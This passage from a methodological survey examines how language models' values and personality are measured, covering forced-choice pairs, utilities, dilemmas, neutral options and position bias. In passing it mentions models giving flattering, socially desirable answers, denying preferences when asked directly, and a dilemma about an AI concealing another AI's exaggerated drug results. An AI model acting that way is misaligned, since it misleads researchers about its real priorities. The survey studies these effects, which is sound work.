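Self-reports are often weakly linked to behaviour in people too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a 2020 review that found correlations of 0 to .20 between self-reports and behavioural measures of the same trait, a range that includes the figure of .09. But people's Big Five scores also predict outcomes over many years, such as divorce and occupational success, and no comparable record exists for language models.

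*Your LLM, Your Style* also cites evidence that assigning a persona in the prompt changes a model's self-reported traits without the changes in behaviour that studies of people would predict. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-reports and behaviour after testing 12 open models, six before post-training and six after. A model whose answers to matched pairs reflect its persona's conscientiousness might still write careless text in that role. None of these studies used desirability-matched pairs, so it remains unknown whether matching brings self-reports any closer to behaviour.

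## Forced choices between values and outcomes

Forced choice suits values better than personality traits. A person can be both diligent and sociable without giving up either, but how much someone values a thing shows mainly in what they give up for it. Almost everyone agrees that honesty and kindness matter, so we learn more about a person's priorities from what they do when the honest answer would hurt a friend than from how they rate the two values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) similarly argues that without a trade-off between two good values, it is hard to infer which one a language model prioritizes.

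Psychological theory also treats values as competing. Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Power, for example, lies opposite universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses the circle to derive 12 pairs of opposed values for testing language models.

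Forced choices don't show the overall level of a respondent's traits or values. This makes matched trait scores hard to interpret, but it matters less for values, because two respondents who both put privacy above creativity will tend to decide alike when those values conflict, however strongly they care about values in general. However, honesty can rank first both for a model that would never lie and for one that lies easily and cares even less about everything else.

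### Pairs of outcomes

In the best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between outcomes rather than named values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Each prompt presented two of these as options A and B, and the model had to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, since answers vary, and showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose "A".

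Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test all of them. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, estimated how much the model liked each outcome, and then added pairs of outcomes that had close estimates and few comparisons so far. Chess tournaments match players with similar results in much the same way.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a mean utility and a variance. As in the questionnaire version, the model divides the difference between two means by the square root of the summed variances, then applies $\Phi$ to get the probability of preferring the first outcome to the second.

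Suppose a model makes the choices below between three outcomes, with ten answers in each order (the counts are invented). If every variance is 0.5, the divisor equals 1, and applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to each choice rate gives the gap between the two outcomes' means.

| Comparison | Times the first was chosen | Gap between the means |
|---|---|---|
| A horse over a kayak | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.52 |
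| A kayak over $10 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 1.04 |
| A horse over $10 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 1.64 |

The first two gaps add up to 1.56, which predicts that the model will choose the horse over $10 about 94% of the time, very close to the observed 95%. One scale therefore fits all three comparisons. Only the gaps matter, so we can set the average utility to zero. Using the first two gaps, the horse has a utility of 0.69, the kayak 0.17 and the $10 −0.87. (A real fit would adjust all three slightly to spread the small discrepancy.)

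Three choice rates are too few to estimate the variances in addition to the means, but comparing each outcome with many others makes that possible. A larger variance means that the model chooses less consistently when that outcome is involved. If the means of two outcomes differ by 1, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5, but only 69% when both are 2.

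If the model had mostly chosen $10 over the horse, no three utilities could have fit its choices, because the horse would have to rank above the kayak, the kayak above the $10, and the $10 above the horse. How well the utilities fit therefore indicates how coherent the choices are.

### Coherence and model size

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more coherently. If a model chose at random, 25% of its comparisons among three outcomes would form a cycle like the one above, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models' preferences were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted more of the choices held back for testing. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

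Coherence alone can't support that conclusion, because a respondent that always chose the more admirable-sounding option would also be coherent. It would rank every option on one scale, so its choices would never form a cycle. Larger models probably also know better what people admire, so their flattering choices would be more consistent than those of smaller models.

A second objection is that fitting a scale to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that real values should carry over to new cases. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder. They kept only the ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could put in the same order. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a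 model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should prefer a stronger version of that outcome at least as often.

Ajayi and colleagues counted how often the win rate never fell from one step to the next:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the model reason before answering improved coherence every time, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one both with and without reasoning. This undercuts the claim that coherence grows with size, at least within one family of recent models.

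A ladder fails the test if its win rate dips even slightly at a single step, even if it otherwise rises steadily. But a flat win rate passes, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score with a win rate of 50% at every step. Ajayi and colleagues add two measures of the trend to help interpret the test results.

### Scaling options instead of respondents

Mazeika and colleagues' model in *Utility Engineering* resembles the Thurstonian model for questionnaires, but its utilities have an average and a random part and no term for a respondent's trait level. Fitting it produces one number per outcome for one language model and doesn't estimate a trait behind the choices.

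A high utility for falling poverty therefore shows only that a model chose that outcome over most others, not that it is benevolent. To infer values, a researcher has to classify the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues did this for power by scoring how much of it each outcome would give an AI, then correlating the scores with the utilities. Larger models were more strongly opposed to coercive power, which could be a value they hold or the answer they recognise as acceptable.

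The difference also affects how desirability can be controlled. When many respondents answer the same matched questionnaire, the thresholds in Okada and colleagues' scoring model absorb any preference that all of them share. When the options themselves are being scaled, no parameter can absorb it, because the appeal of each option is what the researcher wants to measure. An outcome chosen because it sounds good gets a higher utility. Matching is therefore more important for outcomes than for traits, yet *Utility Engineering* did not match its outcomes for desirability, and its list includes both poverty reduction and an asteroid strike. Choosing pairs with similar utilities doesn't solve this, since those utilities come from the model's own choices, which may already favor outcomes that sound good.

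### Educational values

Autenrieth (2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1 in *How AI Systems Think About Education*. A panel of experts, 23 in the main rounds, helped develop 48 principles for AI in teaching. Autenrieth turned each principle into three scenarios, one that follows it, one neutral and one that violates it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of the 144 scenarios ten times each, five in each order, for a total of 102,960 answers.

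GPT-5.1's choices formed a cycle in only 22 of 10,000 randomly drawn triples. The utilities matched the majority choice in 92.79% of the pairs, but they had been fitted to those same pairs. The highest-ranked scenario described automatic adaptation for visually impaired learners (utility 6.62), and the lowest portrayed Western culture as superior (−9.65).

Autenrieth argues that the three versions prevent socially desirable responding, but they seem more likely to encourage it. About two thirds of the pairs combine different kinds of scenario, and 22% combine one that follows a principle with one that violates a principle. The latter are equivalent to a questionnaire block that pairs "Respect others" with "Cut others to pieces".

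The mix of scenarios also makes the low rate of cycles less impressive. Autenrieth compares GPT-5.1 with a respondent who answers at random and produces cycles in about 25% of triples. A better comparison is a respondent who always prefers good scenarios to neutral ones and neutral ones to bad ones, but chooses at random between two of the same kind. This respondent can produce a cycle only when all three scenarios are of the same kind, which happens in about 10.6% of triples. A quarter of those would be cycles, so the overall rate would be about 2.7%. GPT-5.1's 0.22% is still much lower, which suggests that it also had consistent preferences among scenarios of the same kind. Fitting the utilities only to pairs of the same kind could test this.

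Questions on which the experts disagreed are closer to a matched comparison, because neither answer is obviously the approved one. GPT-5.1 chose scenarios about emotional aspects of learning in 60% of the comparisons that included them, a higher rate than for any other area, although the experts reached no consensus on any of the four principles in that area. In a later round, only 5.9% of the experts preferred AI that gives emotional support directly. The model's preference is hard to attribute to professional approval, but a model trained to be warm may still treat warmth as the answer people like.

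### Dilemmas between good values

The *AIRiskDilemmas* dataset, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to balanced options. The researchers derived 16 values, such as truthfulness, care and privacy, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write dilemmas in which an AI must choose between two actions, each supported by one or more of these values. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been exaggerating a drug's results, but reporting this would deprive dying children of the treatment.

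Each time a model chooses between two actions, the choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over the values behind the other. The wins and losses from 3,000 dilemmas give each value an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. For all the leading models, privacy ranked first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. The models differed most on values such as care, which ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Model size usually had little effect on the ranking, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that it did affect coherence.

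Chiu and colleagues intended the dilemmas to have no definite right answer, but that is a weaker condition than matching the actions on desirability. They drew the 3,000 dilemmas at random from a larger set instead of selecting those with equally acceptable actions. A value's rank therefore depends partly on what else the actions associated with it involve. Actions associated with creativity were 2.89 times as likely to involve power seeking as other actions, so a model that avoids power seeking would rank creativity low even if it did not avoid creativity itself.

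The ranks contain some information beyond which actions sound good. Across 28 models, those that rated privacy higher tended to behave more safely on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests (rank correlation 0.51), and those that rated care higher tended to behave less safely (−0.48). If every model had chosen the more respectable action, and all had agreed on which one that was, their rankings would have been identical and could not have correlated with differences in their behaviour.

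Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two named values mattered more. The resulting rankings had little in common with those from the models' choices in dilemmas (rank correlations of −0.115 and −0.318). Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. Either ranking could be the less accurate one, but the gap shows that a forced choice between names like "Privacy" and "Care" reveals little about a model's decisions.

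### What a matched value pair would look like

Nobody seems to have built a value questionnaire for language models with the strict matching that Okada and colleagues used for traits. A designer could start from two opposing values in Schwartz's circle, such as self-direction and security, and write several statements for each. A panel would rate how desirable each statement is, and the designer would pair those with equal ratings. One pair might be:

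- Let people make their own risky decisions.
- Step in when people are about to harm themselves.

Some opposing values are much harder to match for desirability. Most people would find "Protect the weak" more admirable than "Have authority over others". The designer could soften the second statement to "Take the lead when a group needs direction", but that describes helpful leadership more than a desire for power. Matching the pair more closely would therefore make it a worse measure of the original conflict.

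A deeper problem is that desirability and the thing measured are hard to separate. For a trait, how calm someone is and how desirable calmness is are separate questions. For a value, the judge who rates honesty as desirable is more or less saying that they value it. Write $v_i$ for how much the respondent values statement $i$ and $d_i$ for how good it sounds. The choice between statements $i$ and $k$ then depends on

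$$(v_i - v_k) + (d_i - d_k).$$

Matching pairs statements that the judges find about equally desirable. A respondent with the same values as the judges would also value the two statements about equally. A model that shares the judges' values exactly would therefore choose each statement half the time, and so would a model with no values at all. Matched pairs can show where a respondent's values differ from the judges', but not which values they share.

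The choice of raters should depend on whether the questionnaire measures traits or values. For traits, the model's own desirability ratings may be the right ones to match on. For values, those ratings would be very close to what is being measured, so matching statements on them would leave the model's choices to noise. Ratings from a human panel are better for values, and the model's answers would then show how its priorities differ from the panel's.

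A designer could learn more by varying the strength of one statement, as Ajayi and colleagues did with their ladders. The risk in "Let people make their own risky decisions" could rise in steps from a bad haircut to a dangerous climb. If people on average stop favouring freedom at the fourth step and a model stops at the second, the model gives more weight to safety than people do. Repeating the test with a fake-good instruction would show whether the model then switches at a different step.

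### Allowing a neutral answer

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country $X$, they fitted a curve for the utility of saving $N$ lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This result is hard to explain as flattery, since hardly anyone would admire the answer. The researchers also note that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

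But the curve can turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate. As an invented example, suppose that saving one life has a utility 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States, and that $a$ is 0.2 for both countries, so the model's choices depend little on how many lives are saved. Saving $N$ American lives then has the same utility as saving one Japanese life when $0.2 \ln N = 0.46$, which gives $N \approx 10$. Yet if each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. An exchange rate of ten to one may therefore reflect a model's insensitivity to numbers as much as its view of nationality.

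Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o's preference for saving people from some countries over others depended on forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from each of two countries, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original study. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

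The result shows that the ranking depends on the response format, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. "No preference" is the most socially acceptable answer to a question about nationality, so adding it restores a flattering option that the forced choice had removed. Khan and colleagues also averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, and they compared only one life with one life, so they didn't test the trade-offs between numbers of lives on which exchange rates depend.

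Mahajan and colleagues extended the idea, testing 24 models on Chiu and colleagues' 16 values. When comparing named values, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers dropped the neutral answers, ranked the values by the rest, and compared this ranking with the models' forced choices in the dilemmas. Agreement rose markedly for many models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Some of the disagreement between what models say and what they choose therefore seems to come from forcing them to state preferences they don't have or hold only weakly.

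When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to rank the values. They interpret this as a sign that many models have no complete ranking of values in such situations. But "Depends" is a reasonable answer to a moral dilemma, and a cautious model could give it while still leaning strongly towards one action.

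A researcher could distinguish indifference from caution by keeping the neutral option and making the outcomes unequal. In the nationality test, the model could be asked to choose between one life from one country and two, five or ten from another. A model that values lives equally should choose the larger group, whichever country it comes from, and answer "No preference" only when the numbers are the same. A model that uses the neutral option to avoid the subject would keep choosing it even when the choice is between one life and ten.

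## Position effects, indifference and noise in language models' choices

Matching two statements on desirability removes one reason to prefer either of them. Suppose a language model would rate "Am concerned about others" and "Carry out my plans" as equally flattering and about equally accurate descriptions of itself. If it has to choose one, its answer could depend on chance or on a position effect, which is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label, regardless of its content. The more closely the statements match, the smaller the position effect needed to decide the answer.

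### Content plus position

On a graded scale, researchers can separate the two influences by showing the pair twice with the statements swapped. Suppose a model leans one point towards "Carry out my plans" on the 7-point scale, and two points towards whichever statement is on the right. With the plans statement on the right, both leanings raise the answer from the midpoint of 4, giving 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. With it on the left, they oppose each other and the answer is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Someone who saw only the second answer would wrongly conclude that the model prefers "Am concerned about others". Half the difference between the two answers, (7 − 5)/2 = 1, is the leaning towards the plans statement. Their average minus the midpoint, 6 − 4 = 2, is the leaning towards the right.

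This gives exact estimates only if both answers fit on the scale. If the model leaned two points towards the plans statement, its first answer would have to be 8, which is off the scale, so the estimates would be too small.

Position is harder to remove from a plain choice between two options. Let $g$ be how much better statement X suits the model than statement Y, and let $b$ be the pull towards the option listed first, both in the units of the Thurstonian model. The pull helps X when X comes first and hurts it when X comes second, so the probability of choosing X is

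$$\Phi(g+b) \ \text{ if X is first}, \qquad \Phi(g-b) \ \text{ if X is second}.$$

| Preference for X, $g$ | Pull to the first option, $b$ | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Average of both orders | X chosen if there were no pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 89% | 23% | 56% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 2% | 51% | 84% |

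Averaging always preserves the direction of the preference, because the average exceeds 50% only if $\Phi(g+b) > 1-\Phi(g-b) = \Phi(b-g)$, which requires $g > 0$. But averaging shrinks the measured preference, and a strong pull can reduce it to almost nothing. In the last row, a model that would otherwise choose X 84% of the time ends up at 51%. If researchers asked the question ten times in each order, there would be about a four-in-five chance that this model chose the first option all 20 times, giving a 50–50 split. A model with no preference would give the same split if it always answered "A", and would give it on average if it chose at random.

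### "Always A" as a sign of indifference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that answers "A" in both orders of the options is expressing indifference in the only way the prompt allows, so they averaged over both orders. On pairs where the models had no confident preference, GPT-4o often favoured the letter "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Such order effects were rarer in larger models.

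Mazeika and colleagues' best example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. So GPT-4o chose by letter only when the two options were close in value. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices, across many models. The researchers call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of indicating neutrality.

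A bias towards answering "A" would produce the same results. If a model's answers contain little randomness, it answers "A" in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than the bias, and otherwise follows its preference. GPT-4o would then choose the car over $1,000, $10,000 over the car, and "A" at some amounts in between. The better fit after averaging the two orders doesn't distinguish the explanations either. A utility scale has no term for position, so it can't fit choices that change when the options swap places, and averaging removes those changes whatever caused them.

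The explanations make different predictions when one option improves slightly. A respondent who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should prefer $4,000 to the car. A respondent with a pull towards "A" may keep answering "A" at $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000, until the money is attractive enough to overcome that pull. A researcher could raise the sum in small steps and measure the range of sums that still get the answer "A". A wide range would mean that many of the 50–50 results conceal real preferences. GPT-4o's published answers show only that its range lies between $1,000 and $10,000.

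Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. The test is more informative about the utilities than about the pull toward one label or position, because averaging over both orders would have cancelled that pull under each set of labels.

### Leaning to one side across 56 models

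Rating scales provide better evidence that indifference is not a complete explanation, because they give a model no second option to be indifferent about. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model rated each statement from 1 to 5 in a fresh session at temperature zero.

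They describe each answer as the midpoint of the scale plus a trait, a directional bias and noise. The trait pushes answers to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" in opposite directions, while a bias towards high or low numbers pushes both the same way. The same arithmetic as in the swapped pair above separates the two. Half the difference between the average answers to positively and negatively keyed statements estimates the trait, and the mean of those two averages minus the midpoint estimates the bias.

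Among people, those who gave high ratings to the positively keyed statements gave low ones to the negatively keyed statements, with correlations between −.69 and −.82 for the five traits. Among the models, the correlations ran from +.61 to +.81. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation $\rho$ into the share of variation between respondents that comes from the bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

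where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias and $\sigma_\theta^2$ that of the trait. For neuroticism, this gives (1 + .68)/2 = 84% for the models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% for people. Over all five traits, the share was 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but leaving them out only lowers the models' share to between 78% and 87%.

These percentages describe differences between models, not how much bias contributes to a single answer. If all 56 models had nearly the same personality, even a modest bias would account for most of the differences between them. But the bias was also large in absolute terms, averaging 0.48 on the paper's index for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't statistically significant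 for any trait.

Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the bias isn't a general habit of agreeing. It was also stable within each model, so it isn't noise, and repeating the questionnaire would reproduce it.

The 81–90% doesn't carry over directly to forced choice, because a pair of statements has no "agree" end to lean towards. A model can still prefer a label or a position, though, and Meyer and colleagues found this bias in tasks where the respondent chooses between gambles. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that always answers "B" looks like a consistent risk-taker. When the riskier gamble was A about as often as B, the models' consistency disappeared, and on one behavioural task the usual reliability statistic fell to −0.52. In one of the gambling tasks, the order of the options coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses,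 so the label is not the only possible cause there. Still, the tasks show no sign that choosing between options protects a model from directional bias, and the bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality questionnaire.

Meyer and colleagues add that their analysis measures self-flattery as part of the trait. Balancing the keys therefore reveals when a model favours one end of the scale, but not when it flatters itself. Desirability matching makes self-flattery difficult but leaves any bias towards an option's position or label intact, or even stronger relative to the remaining influences on the model's choice. A questionnaire needs both desirability matching and swapped option orders to address both problems.

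### What a consistency of .78 to .93 means

Li and colleagues showed each block of three statements in all six orders, so every statement appeared twice in each position. A model that ranked statements only by position would therefore score zero on every trait. Position can't favour a trait in their results, but it can shrink the differences between traits.

Li and colleagues used a consistency index to measure how much the order of the statements mattered. For each of the three pairs of statements in a block, they counted the orders, out of six, in which the model ranked each statement above the other, took the larger count, and divided by six. The index is the average over all pairs and blocks. It ranged from .784 to .928 across the six models, and they describe all of these values as high.

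They look less impressive next to what an uninformative respondent would score. If a model ranked the statements at random, each pair would be like six tosses of a coin, and the larger count would average

$$\frac{20\times 3 + 30\times 4 + 12\times 5 + 2\times 6}{64} = \frac{252}{64} \approx 3.94,$$

where the weights are the numbers of ways to get a 3–3, 4–2, 5–1 or 6–0 split. Dividing by six gives .66. A model that ranked purely by place would put each statement above the other in exactly three orders, and would score .50, the lowest possible value.

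The index for the rating scale is 1 minus a seventh of the gap between a model's average scores on positively keyed and reverse-scored negatively keyed statements. Li and colleagues say that it ranges from 0 to 1, but two averages on a scale from 1 to 7 can differ by at most 6, so it can't fall below .14. The two indices also react to noise in opposite ways:

| Respondent | Forced-choice index | Rating index |
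|---|---|---|
| Follows a stable preference | 1 | 1 |
| Answers at random | .66 | About .97 |
| Ranks purely by place (forced choice) or always answers 7 (ratings) | .50 | .14 |

Random ratings score well because they average about 4 for both positively and negatively keyed statements, which the index counts as agreement. The .97 assumes that all seven ratings are equally likely and uses the study's ten repetitions and actual mix of statements, which ranges from 12 of each kind for openness to 18 positively and 6 negatively keyed ones for extraversion. The rating index detects a model that leans to one end of the scale but is barely affected by careless answers. Comparing the two indices can't show which format is more reliable, although Li and colleagues use them for that purpose.

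The next table puts the forced-choice index on a scale from 0 for random answers to 100% for perfect consistency.

| Model | Forced-choice index | Distance from random to perfect | Rating index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | .784 | 37% | .853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .824 | 49% | .333 |
| GPT-3.5 | .858 | 59% | .777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .901 | 71% | .668 |
| GPT-4o | .923 | 78% | .733 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .928 | 79% | .701 |

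GLM-4 9B has the lowest forced-choice index and the highest rating index, the pattern careless answers would produce. DeepSeek-V3 ranked two statements the same way in an average of 5.6 of the six presentation orders, so most of its rankings clearly depended on content.

The index doesn't show what caused the inconsistency. Because Li and colleagues ran this comparison at temperature zero, most of the changes must come from the order of the statements. But order can have a consistent effect, such as a bias towards the first-listed statement, or an erratic one that differs from block to block. Li and colleagues don't report how often each model ranked the first-listed statement highest, which would distinguish the two.

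### Left and right in matched pairs

Okada and colleagues randomized which statement in each pair appeared on the left, but each model judged each pair only once for a given persona and instruction. They therefore cannot estimate bias toward the left or right by comparing a model's answers to the same pair with the statements swapped.

All nine models share one set of thresholds for each pair, so the thresholds can absorb part of such a pull. If every model were pulled to the right by the same amount, and each statement always appeared on the same side, the thresholds would shift and the trait scores would be unaffected. If the sides varied between personas, the pull would favour each statement about half the time, so it would act as noise and lower the recovery.

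Shared thresholds can't account for differences in how far models lean to one side. Suppose one of nine models leans to the right by 0.9 on the scale of $\eta_p$ and the others don't lean at all. The thresholds settle near the average lean, 0.1, and the remaining 0.8 distorts that model's trait scores. How much it distorts a trait depends on how evenly the trait's 12 statements are split between the two sides. If the researchers assigned sides at random, a given trait would have a six-six split only 23% of the time.

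A constant lean toward one side would largely cancel when Okada and colleagues subtract the honest score from the fake-good score, provided that the statements stay on the same sides. But a lean can also make a questionnaire look resistant to faking. Under the honest instruction, a model playing a persona has a reason to choose, because one statement usually fits the persona better. When told to make the best possible impression, the model may set the persona aside and judge the two statements equally impressive. If it then always leans to the right, or answers "about the same", its fake-good scores no longer depend on the persona and average out near the middle of the scale. The honest scores of 50 personas whose traits vary around zero also average out near the middle, so the average change is small, just as it would be if the model had stayed in character.

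Recovery of the persona under the honest instruction can't rule out that position or noise determined the model's choices under the fake-good instruction. If recovery under the fake-good instruction fell to zero, position or noise would have replaced the persona, and the small effect size would not be evidence of an accurate self-description.

### Letters, places and balanced orders

A model that keeps answering "A" may favour the letter or the first position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reports that Zheng et al. (2024) found the letter to be the main cause. Moving the letters to different positions changed little. Removing them and letting the model judge the text of each option cut GPT-3.5's unevenness on exam questions from 5.5 to 1.0 on the study's measure. The preferred letter differed between models. On 1,000 questions with evenly distributed correct answers, one Llama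 model chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose "C" most often, at 32.3%. Telling the models that the order was random didn't remove the preference.

Newer models are much less affected by answer position when a question has a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to about 14,000 exam questions under each of four letters in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter. Averaged over four styles of prompt, the gap was 20.7 percentage points for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Asking a model to think step by step usually narrowed the gap, and the researchers describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune. The improvement was weaker outside English. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English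 and 20.8 in Chinese.

This is a poor guide to matched pairs. In the simple model above, an exam question has a large $g$ for any AI model that can answer it correctly, so a moderate pull rarely changes the choice, whereas desirability matching removes one source of $g$. Extended reasoning might help a model detect a real difference between the statements, but it might also produce a justification for whichever statement the pull is towards. The exam results also can't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place, because the letters always appeared in alphabetical order.

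GYROval shows how position can affect a value questionnaire. Its 224 scenarios each offer two defensible courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices that express one pole of a cultural value, such as independence as opposed to obedience. Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order in the main run. They then found that the option expressing the scored pole came second in 129 (91.5%) of the 141 scenarios that a word-based check could classify. A model that chose the second option ten percentage points more often than its values warranted would therefore gain about 8 points on the scale (10 × .915 − 10 × .085).

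Didenko and colleagues also found that the ranking of the 20 models stayed similar across topics and roles. For the 11 models also tested in Russian and at a second temperature, it stayed similar across those conditions too. This doesn't rule out a position effect, because a model's preference for the second option could persist across all these conditions and help keep the ranking stable. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its sample size and effect sizes are missing from the records. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to rerun some of the models with the options swapped.

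A balanced design avoids the problem from the start. Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, such as how to share responsibilities within a family, each with ten answers, one for each of ten cultural regions. Within each subject area, they arranged the answers in a Latin square, so that every region's answer appeared equally often in each position. The models chose the Nordic answer 20.2% of the time and the Eastern European one 5.6%, where chance would give 10%. With this arrangement, a preference for the first or last position can't explain the difference.

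Rahman and Salam call the ordering effects negligible, by which they mean a Cramér's V below 0.10. Cramér's V measures how unevenly the choices fall across the ten positions. That limit is generous with ten options, because a model could choose the first option 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as chance, and still stay within it. By the same calculation, the Nordic preference alone would score 0.11. The balanced order protects their averages more than the small size of the effect does. However, balancing does not control for desirability. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its own region, not that all ten sounded equally good, so the Nordic answers may have been chosen most often partly because they were the most agreeable.

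### Checks that a study should report

An average over both orders gives the same figure for several quite different respondents:

| Respondent | Chooses the first-listed option | Choice changes when the same prompt is repeated | Choice changes when the options are swapped | Average for either option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference | 50% | Never | Never | 0% or 100% |
| Always takes the first option | 100% | Never | Always | 50% |
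| Tosses a coin | 50% | Half the time | Half the time | 50% |

Didenko and colleagues recommend similar statistics for questions without a right answer. A study of matched statements would need to report the following, separately for each model:

- **The share of choices that went to each place or label, before any averaging.** On a graded scale, this is the average answer as displayed, which should be close to 4 when every pair appears in both orders.
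- **How often the choice changed when the statements swapped places, next to how often it changed when the identical prompt was repeated.** If 30% of choices change after a swap and 10% after a repetition, order matters beyond ordinary randomness.
- **A version with the labels reversed,** so that the first option is "B" and the second is "A". This shows whether the model follows the letter or the place.
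- **The scores that random and purely positional answers would get** on any consistency index.
- **Recovery under the fake-good instruction, and the share of "about the same" answers under each instruction.** Both would show whether a model stopped using the content of the statements when it tried to impress.

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of prompts, but many studies already run that many by repeating the same prompt. Didenko and colleagues sent most of their models each scenario 30 times in one order at temperature zero and got nearly identical answers, so they could have swapped the options in half of those runs without adding any prompts. For Okada and colleagues' 30 pairs, a second order would bring the total to 60 answers per persona and instruction, the same number as on the rating scale. The extra answers would add less information about the traits than 30 new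 pairs, but the researchers could use them to estimate how much each model favors one side and subtract that effect.
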